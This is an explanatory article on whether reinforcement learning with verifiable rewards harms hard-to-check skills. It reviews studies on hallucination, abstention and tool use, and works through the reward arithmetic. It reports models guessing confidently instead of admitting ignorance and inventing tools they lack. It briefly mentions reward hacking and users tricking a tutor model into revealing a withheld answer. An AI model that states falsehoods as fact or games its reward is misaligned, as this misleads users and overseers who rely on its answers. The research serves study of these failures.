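# Are losses in hard-to-check skills inherent to reasoning training, or a passing phase?

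## What does reasoning training reward, and what does it leave unscored?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, with an unusually full account of how it trained the model. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a form of scored trial and error, on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Some of these models then did worse than their predecessors at things no program had checked. Most visibly, they made up facts more often. Researchers disagree about whether such losses come from the method itself or from early ways of applying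 it.

### From pretraining to reasoning training

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of what a model knows. An optimiser adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. The model underneath DeepSeek-R1 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has had no particular training in answering questions.

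In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to produce similar responses and so to behave like an assistant. This also makes it depend on what the examples contain, and Guo and colleagues argue that responses written by people often leave out the reflection and self-checking that hard problems need.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences uses comparisons instead of examples. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. A preference for one response over another can reflect tone, clarity and tact, so developers have usually relied on this stage to train qualities nobody can define exactly. But the score only predicts a judgement, and a model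 can learn to raise it without writing anything better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people to judge them. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

Reasoning training keeps the trial and error but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that scores an answer as right or wrong without any judgement. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in mathematics a simple function can check answers without human feedback. In his review of 2025, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as that year's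 major new training stage. He added that it used computing power originally meant for pretraining, so models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. Verifiable rewards, previously a marginal signal, therefore had a large share in shaping the finished model.

### One step, followed through

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that Guo and colleagues trained without any fine-tuning beforehand, wrote sixteen separate responses to each problem. Each response could contain up to 32,768 tokens of working (65,536 later in the run) and had to end with a final answer in a fixed format. A program compared that answer with the stored one and gave 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the problem were to find the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, for example, a response would score 1 only if its final answer was 10,000. A second, equally weighted reward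 went to responses that put their working between the right markers.

Say that all sixteen responses use the markers properly, so that the second reward makes no difference between them, and that four pass the answer check. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each response against its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The optimiser changes the network so that every token in the four passing responses becomes a little more probable and every token in the other twelve a little less. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable. If all sixteen responses pass or all sixteen fail, their scores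 are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each using 512 responses to 32 problems. Over the run, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one of the four passing responses credits the formula to a mathematician who had nothing to do with it, the tokens in that false claim get +1.73, as do the tokens in the arithmetic. A passing response that switches between two languages gets the same advantage as a clear one. A failing response that sets out its steps clearly and admits that it is unsure of one of them gets −0.58 on all its tokens, including those in the admission. A final answer of "I don't know" gets 0 from the answer check, the same as a confident wrong answer.

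Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training which scores only the final answer still favours sound reasoning, so long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Let α be the chance that a response with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that a response with faulty reasoning does, p the share of responses that reason soundly, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of responses, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ for a soundly reasoned response and −p(α − β) ÷ σ for a faulty one. With α at 0.8, β at 0.2 and a quarter of the responses sound, these are roughly +0.94 and −0.31.

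Wen and colleagues also tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model, counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A small language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that judge's reliability, which the researchers checked manually.

The same algebra applies to any feature of a response, not only sound reasoning. The average push on a feature is proportional to α − β, the difference the feature makes to the chance of passing. When the task is to sum the odd numbers, courtesy doesn't change that chance, and neither does a false aside about who discovered the formula, so on average the reward doesn't push either one up or down. It pushes down habits that make correct answers less likely.

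R1-Zero fits this fairly well. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which helped readers but slightly lowered the model's performance. R1-Zero is an extreme case, though, because DeepSeek deliberately skipped the fine-tuning that normally teaches a model to write for people. The released DeepSeek-R1 had both fine-tuning and preference rewards.

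### A scale of checkability

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that AI systems have solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he also points out that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular.

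Tasks with an exact check are at one end of the scale. They include problems with a numerical answer, programs that must pass unit tests (small automatic trials of whether code behaves as it should), and multiple-choice questions. Even these checks can be noisy, since a blind guess at a four-option question passes one time in four. Some tasks that lack an exact check can be given one if someone builds it in advance. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was too hard to determine. But for competition programming problems with no public tests, it had a model write candidate tests, then filtered them using submissions already known to be right or wrong.

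The next category is claims that someone can look up. A short question with one agreed answer is almost as easy to mark as arithmetic, once somebody has written the answer key. But Wei observes that checking all the claims in an essay with dozens of them can take longer than writing the essay did, even if every claim is checkable.

Experts can grade other kinds of work by criteria. A doctor can list what a good reply to a patient must include, and a language model acting as judge, called a grader, can mark each item as present or absent. Such a list is called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a "verification gap" that separates mathematics and code from open-ended tasks, where no program can settle correctness.

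Taste is even harder to check, and so is judgement whose results come years later, but for different reasons. Careful readers disagree about prose and tact, so these lack Wei's first property, and more time would not settle the disagreement. Whether a novel diet, Wei's own example, benefits people does have a definite answer, but finding it takes years, and reinforcement learning needs a score within seconds or minutes.

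Factual accuracy falls in the middle of this scale and covers a wide range of it. Factual claims are true or false in a way that prose style is not, and Chen and colleagues count factual accuracy among the qualities that break down into separate yes-or-no checks. Checking is often slow, though, because a long answer mixes many claims and each has to be looked up. Where an answer key exists, developers could also reward admitted doubt by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The reward in the step above neither checks individual claims nor credits admitted doubt. The basic recipe therefore leaves factual accuracy unscored, but a developer could start scoring it with moderate effort. The most conspicuous losses also appeared in factual accuracy, which makes a later recovery hard to interpret. Models may state fewer falsehoods because training in general got better, or because developers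 began to reward accuracy, and only the first explanation gives much reason to expect similar gains in prose or long-range judgement.

### Regression and lag

People often confuse two complaints about reasoning models. A regression is a drop in some ability compared with either the same model before reasoning training or its predecessor. A lag is an improvement that is slower than the improvement in mathematics or code.

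OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated more than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a test of publicly known facts about people. It presented false statements as fact at a rate of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for o1, according to the table that Willison (2025) copied from OpenAI's report. Its accuracy also rose, from 0.47 to 0.59. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. Both are reasoning models, and they may differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that hallucination increased but not why.

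Between the stages that Guo and colleagues call Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek's model went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and no preference rewards. Its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. On ArenaHard, a similar test of user preference, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.2, so the same run showed slower progress on one preference test and a loss on another. After the last stage, which added preference rewards, its AlpacaEval score was 87.6%.

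### Three readings

On a strict reading, training against verifiers causes losses in hard-to-check skills whatever else developers do. On a default reading, it causes them unless the neglected skills get their own reward signal. On a transitional reading, the losses come from immature training recipes and fade as the recipes improve. All three are compatible with hard-to-check skills improving more slowly than others, so telling them apart requires evidence from cases where those skills got worse and from attempts to restore them.

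| Reading | Newer models | Skills that still have no reward signal | Skills that have been given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Losses persist, and grow with more training against verifiers | Fall | Fall all the same |
| Default | Gains where developers added a signal, losses elsewhere | Fall | Recover |
| Transitional | Losses shrink across the board | Recover | Recover |

The last column can refute the strict reading but cannot distinguish between the other two. That would require a skill that nobody has rewarded, which is hard to find because companies rarely publish a full list of their rewards. When they do disclose details, the preference stage covers many skills. DeepSeek's 66,000 general prompts, for example, included creative writing, editing, role-play and factual questions. Even a vague reward signal counts, so a defender of the default reading can always suspect that one caused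 an unexplained recovery.

Published experiments do not yet agree even about hallucination. Hu, Gu and colleagues' survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that Yao and colleagues found more hallucination after reinforcement learning alone or fine-tuning alone, while the full sequence of both could reduce it. That favours the transitional reading, since the added step was an ordinary part of training and not a reward for accuracy. In the same survey, Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning, as both the strict and default readings predict.

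## Which abilities got worse after reasoning training?

The clearest evidence that an ability fell comes from giving one model the same questions before and after a training run. Many published studies instead compare a reasoning model with a related one, such as its predecessor or a chat model from the same family. The two usually differ in more than their reasoning training, so a lower score may have another cause.

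### False claims about people

OpenAI (2025) published a comparison of the looser kind in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report that accompanied their release in April 2025. The comparison covers two tests. PersonQA has questions on publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand factual questions with short answers.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
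|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. That doesn't explain o3's result, which OpenAI attributed to a tendency to make more claims, though it said the cause needed more research.

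The table allows a rough check on this explanation, assuming that both rates are shares of all questions (the card does not define them precisely). On PersonQA, o1 gave neither a correct answer nor a hallucination on 37% of questions, compared with 8% for o3. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more hallucinations. So o3 did make more claims, but the extra ones were wrong more often than right. On SimpleQA, o3's two rates add up to 100%, which means it answered practically every question, while o1 left about 9% unanswered. Per hundred questions, o3 gave two more correct answers and seven more hallucinations.

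By this arithmetic, o3 abstained less often than o1 but did not have less knowledge. The card does not identify which training change caused this.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four small open models before and after training. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The tests used three sets of questions that have no answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. They measured the share of questions on which a model replied "I don't know".

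Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, most refusal rates were below 10% and several were zero.

To repair this, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable competition problems into unsolvable ones, for instance by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver learns the average of the rest. Without the words "starting from 1", many sets of numbers fit. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on unanswerable problems worked out that it had two unknowns and replied that it didn't know.

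They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those problems only. They kept the rest of the training the same, which makes this the best-controlled comparison in the literature on these losses. Refusals on the word problems rose from 8% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from zero to 79% for the Llama model. On the factual questions, which are very different from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals rose from 9% to 99%. The smallest model's refusals on the word problems reached only 4%, and it needed 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse.

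Mathematical ability mostly declined only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and stayed at 72% on a harder set. The largest losses, 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models, came on a contest set with only 40 questions. Losses grew with the share of unanswerable problems in training. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

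The study's design limits what these numbers can show. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted, so a response that pointed out the missing condition in other words scored as a failure. The models' refusal rates were also low to begin with, and the remedy raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's far above its original 30%, so it taught a new habit more than it restored an old one. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% of them correct, which suggests that roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was still solvable or broken. All the solvable test questions were mathematical, so Song and colleagues did not test whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many that have answers.

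Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning training inherently makes models worse at abstaining, because the same kind of training that lowered refusals raised them once the reward took refusals into account.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss with a different set of questions, AbstentionBench, which they built from 20 datasets. Reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average, according to Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. That average covers only two pairs of models.

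### Calling tools that are not there

A model that works as an agent can call software tools, such as a clock or a weather service, and should recognise when it lacks the one it needs. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests that each required a particular tool, covering 296 tools in total. In one condition the model had no tools and was asked, for example, for the current time in Park Forest Village. In the other it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asked about the weather. A grader counted how often the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead of admitting that it couldn't help.

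Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 34.8% of requests that came with no tool and 54.7% of those that came with an irrelevant one. After reinforcement learning on tool-using tasks, the rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. This is not very surprising, because such training rewards tool calls. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the same starting model on GSM8K alone, which involves no tools. Both hallucination rates still rose as accuracy in mathematics improved, so the model got worse at a skill that was not part of its training.

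They also argue that the increase in hallucination is associated with reasoning itself, not with reinforcement learning in general. When they ran the tool training without requiring the model to think first, the rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. But this version also learned much less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the version that reasoned reached 0.45. The difference in hallucination could therefore reflect how much each model had learned. A run without reasoning that reached the same task score would separate these explanations.

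The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's written output. A version of Qwen2.5-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 74.3% of the requests with no tool, and distillation raised the equivalent Llama model's rate from 62.5% to 96.3%.

Yin and colleagues tried two repairs on the model with the 90.2% hallucination rate. Telling it to use only the tools listed lowered the rate to just 87.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, lowered it to 55.8% but also cut the task score from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably lowers ability. This seems too strong for two repairs on one model, both applied after the damage was done. Song and colleagues, who included refusals in the reward during training, saw a smaller loss of ability, although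 their task was different.

### Recalling facts: twelve pairs

Results for factual recall are more mixed. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on 17,944 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They grouped the pairs by how the developers had trained the reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

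| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | Same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
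| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
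| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three that had reinforcement learning alone declined on TriviaQA, one by 30 points. The five that only learned to imitate reasoning declined on Yao and colleagues' average of the two tests.

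Calibration followed the same pattern in four models. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then measured the error between that confidence and how often the answer was right, with 0 being perfect. GLM-4-Z1-32B had an error of 0.120, down from 0.146 in its base model. The error rose by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero, and by 0.073 and 0.015 in two models trained only with fine-tuning.

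A model can become more accurate and still hallucinate more, as OpenAI's o3 did. Counting only its correct answers would have missed the increase in hallucination. Some declines in accuracy may not involve invented facts. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% showed what Yao and colleagues call flaw repetition, where the model repeats the same thought and can reach its length limit before it answers.

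Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, measured hallucination more directly and found the opposite for one of the same pairs. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three hallucination tests, and the reasoning models did worse, including DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Only two of the six, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled from R1's output, so their results are better evidence about imitation than about reinforcement learning.

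The two findings about R1 may both be right, because the tests measure different skills. SimpleQA requires a model to retrieve an obscure fact. In HaluEval, one of Li and Ng's tests, the model sees two candidate answers and has to pick the true one. R1 could have become better at retrieving facts and worse at judging claims put in front of it. Li and Ng looked at 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This is consistent with R1 having become worse at judging claims, but they chose only questions that R1 had failed, so the sample can't show how often R1 goes wrong.

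### Why these pairs do not isolate a cause

Yao and colleagues' table does not prove that reinforcement learning does harm by itself or that fine-tuning beforehand prevents it, because the models in the different groups come from different developers, who used different data, rewards and training lengths. Yao and colleagues did not train any of the models, and they say that a stricter study would have to control for these differences.

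The baselines also differ in kind. Because DeepSeek-V3's base model was too expensive to run, they compared R1 with the V3 chat model, which had its own training beyond the base model. They compared Qwen3-32B with thinking on to the same model with thinking off, which measures the effect of thinking while answering but not the effect of training. They compared GLM-4-Z1-32B with a raw base model that had only three worked examples to show it what an answer should look like.

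R1's better recall may also come partly from the preference rewards in its last training stage, which covered some factual questions. We therefore can't tell from this pair whether the gain came from the complete sequence of ordinary training, as the transitional reading would suggest, or from a reward that happened to cover facts, as the default reading would.

An experiment that could isolate the cause would start several copies of one model from the same point and change a single thing, for instance the reward, while holding the data, the length of the run and the test questions fixed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, turned this into a formal criterion. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, each relative to a matched control. A trade-off exists if

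ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that would matter, which the experimenters choose before the test. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to support both inequalities at once.

Yu and colleagues applied this criterion to 58 sources, 34 of them from a collection of 312 papers and company reports available by the end of August 2026. None met it, even when they relaxed the requirements on thresholds and uncertainty. They add that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not rule out harm. Their criterion covers only factual reliability, and they class Yin and colleagues' tool results as failures of action. It is therefore consistent to hold that reasoning training made some models abstain less and that nobody has yet shown that it makes them worse at facts.

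### Thinking longer and training longer

A reasoning model differs from its non-reasoning counterpart in its training and in how much it writes before answering. Changing only the amount of thinking helps separate these effects, and *HalluWorld* (2026) reports such an experiment on two recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the high setting. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at its maximum, with the clearest increase on causal questions, from 19.7% to 27.1%.

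In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, although they abstained more often when asked only whether something exists. Allowing more reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate, however. The open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, though this comparison is imperfect because the model tended to hit its length limit at the medium and high settings.

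The results of Yin and colleagues' tool test are less uniform. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available, a difference of about four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool present, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, a substantial increase. The amount of thinking seems to matter in some settings, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between reasoning models and others. The rest must come from how developers built the models, which includes reasoning training.

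### Instruction following, safety and social reasoning

Few studies measure abilities other than hallucination and abstention before and after reasoning training. Yin and colleagues checked instruction following because a general decline there might have explained the jump in invented tools. After the tool-use training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, which tests basic instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request. They describe these scores as stable. The drop may be real, but it comes from one model and is far too small to account for the jump in invented tools.

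OpenAI compared the finished models on safety behaviour and found o3 roughly level with o1. On a hard set of requests for harmful content, o3 responded acceptably to 82% of requests involving hateful threats, compared with 91% for o1, but to all requests for self-harm instructions, compared with 85% for o1. When users tried to trick a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away an answer that its system message told it to withhold, o3 withheld it in 91% of cases and o1 in all of them. These results provide little evidence about skills that training neglects, because OpenAI trains its reasoning models directly on its safety policies.

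None of these before-and-after tests measures social reasoning, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. The closest result is DeepSeek's drop on ArenaHard, but that test measures a judge's preferences between responses, not how well a model understands people.

### How firm each loss is

The loss of abstention has the best support. Song and colleagues found it in four models they compared before and after training, Kirichenko and colleagues found it with other questions, and o3's PersonQA figures also support it. The main doubt is whether it holds for larger models, since the controlled experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters that seldom refused even before reasoning training.

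The evidence on tool hallucination comes from one group's benchmark. Its most relevant finding here, that tool hallucination rose after mathematics-only training, was measured in a single model with 7 billion parameters. The PersonQA result comes from OpenAI's test of its own models, and the small decline in instruction following was seen in one training run.

The evidence on factual recall differs by training method. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning was associated with lower TriviaQA scores in all three of Yao and colleagues' model pairs, some by a wide margin, but few developers release models trained that way as finished products. Yao and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard route for flagship models. With that method, their four pairs improved, while Li and Ng's two got worse. DeepSeek-R1 is in both sets.

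## Why would training against a checker harm what the checker does not see?

The general case for expecting reasoning training to damage other skills has three premises. Training improves whatever the reward measures. The network uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) for everything it does, so training also changes skills that the reward ignores. Developers put most of their effort into tasks that are easy to check and neglect the rest. All three premises are largely true, but they don't establish whether the ignored skills will get better or worse. Two other mechanisms are more specific. The usual reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance, and it gives credit to false statements that happen to come before a right answer.

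### Training improves what the reward measures

Wei bases his verifier's law on the argument that neural networks learn most when they can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information, and that a fast, reliable check makes both possible. He therefore equates being able to verify solutions to a task with being able to build a reinforcement learning environment for it. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can quickly check whether the eleven fit in a proposed hexagon and measure its size, and smaller is always better. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

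Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier software. In *Verifiability*, he says that hand-written programs automate what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. He describes reinforcement learning as practice, which needs an environment where the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Without such an environment, the model has to learn a task by generalising from other tasks, which Karpathy treats as a matter of luck, or by imitating examples, which he considers a weaker method.

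Neither Wei nor Karpathy claims that unverifiable skills get worse. Wei predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much better at verifiable tasks. Karpathy writes that creative and strategic tasks "lag by comparison", and his remark about generalisation allows for some improvement in them. So the verifier's law explains why these skills would lag, but not why they would get worse.

Uneven skills are also weak evidence of what causes the unevenness. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach relays one of Karpathy's examples, in which models that excel at code and mathematics can still advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. Karpathy attributes such gaps largely to what reinforcement learning covers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute the same mistake to pretraining. They argue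 that ordinary text links short distances with walking so often that the model responds to "50 metres" and neglects the car.

They tested this idea with 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that broadly fitted two similar people and then adding a fact that ruled one out. In one version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Models made many errors despite getting the relevant facts right in separate questions, so missing knowledge can't explain all of them. The researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so they haven't shown that it causes the errors. But their explanation is plausible enough that a gap in a finished model is not, by itself, evidence of damage from reinforcement learning.

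### The same weights hold the other skills

A training step that makes good mathematical answers more likely changes weights that the model also uses to write condolence letters. Basic calculus shows what follows. Let R be the average reward and U the quality of some skill that the reward ignores. Let r and u be the directions in which to change the weights to raise R and U fastest. A small step of size η along r changes U by about

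ΔU ≈ η (r · u)

The product r · u is positive if the two skills call for similar changes to the weights, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Sharing weights therefore makes side effects likely, but they can be good or bad. The direction is more predictable if earlier training has already brought U close to its best. Then u is almost zero, and the remaining effect is smaller but nearly always harmful, because most movements away from a peak lead down. This loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a short run does little harm, but a long one may do a good deal.

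The evidence on how large the drift is in practice is mixed. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models by reinforcement learning on factual questions. As a control, they tracked false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set. Recall of these statements rose by only 0.17 percentage points on average, so training on some facts had little effect on the models' beliefs about others. The test was narrow, with one pass over 3,609 questions and no measure of anything but facts.

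The main evidence for drift is Yin and colleagues' finding that training a model only on mathematics led it to make up more tools. They also looked inside the network and, according to Ravikumar, found that the internal patterns behind reliable tool use became unstable in the early and middle layers, while those behind general reasoning stayed stable. It looks as if the training damaged tool use as a side effect. Ravikumar prefers another explanation, that the mathematics problems taught the model always to produce an answer, even to requests it should have declined.

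Song and colleagues found that training on unanswerable mathematics problems also taught most of their models to refuse unanswerable factual questions. This gives some support to this explanation, because training on one kind of question could correct a general habit of answering but would be unlikely to repair random damage to the weights so cleanly. They did not test tool use, though, so the evidence is indirect.

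Many training recipes include a drift penalty, which should help keep the model from changing too much. Atmakuru and Goyal tested one at a commonly used strength, and it reduced the memorisation of errors that the training had rewarded only from 5.66 to 5.14. At that strength, the penalty protects only weakly against harm that the reward itself causes. It may work better against aimless drift, which they did not measure separately.

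Supervised examples of a neglected skill might also help preserve it. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was surprised that fine-tuning on conversations quickly turned a base model into an assistant that kept its knowledge from pretraining. This is only a recollection, and it concerns imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it is an example of a large change in behaviour that left intact an ability the fine-tuning did not train. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the four models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning also improved at recall.

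Suppose, however, that the two skills do conflict, so that r · u is negative. Developers who can measure U can add it to the reward with a weight λ, so that each step follows r + λu. U then changes by η(r · u + λ|u|²) per step, and it stops falling once λ reaches −(r · u) ÷ |u|². At that weight R still rises, at sin²φ times its former speed, where φ is the angle between r and u. If the angle is 120 degrees, the trained skill improves at three-quarters of its former speed while the other skill holds steady. R stops improving only if r and u point in exactly opposite directions.

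Drift therefore supports the default reading better than the strict one. But the calculation assumes small steps and an accurate measure of U, and hard-to-check skills lack an accurate measure. For a skill such as tact, the best available measure might be so noisy that adding it to the reward would do little good. The strict reading would then hold well enough in practice, though the cause would be poor measurement rather than an incompatibility between reinforcement learning and tact.

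### Laboratories work where checks are cheap

The premise about effort is about budgets and habits, so it can change without any advance in the training method. Mathematics and code are easy to check partly because people had already written the answer keys and tests, and Wei points out that doing similar work beforehand can make other tasks easier to check. Karpathy has since added that expected revenue also influences which tasks labs include in reinforcement learning.

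The habits a model learns also play a part. Atmakuru and Goyal argue that developers designed the current training recipe for reasoning tasks and then applied it to factual questions. The recipe rewards only the final answer and encourages a model to propose ideas, abandon them and try others. This helps when the model has to work out the answer, but when it only has to recall a fact, such as the location of Mount Everest, the same behaviour mainly produces false locations.

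This premise fits both the default and the transitional readings. If developers neglected factual accuracy because it was expensive to check and nobody was paying for it, they have a reason to work on it once customers complain about invented facts. They have less reason to spend money on a skill that customers rarely notice is missing.

### A reward for guessing

The usual reward directly discourages abstaining, so drift is not needed to explain the losses in abstention. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model that is 10% sure of its answer gains 0.1 on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining. Guessing is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right.

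A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model that answers with confidence p can expect to score

p − c(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
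| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

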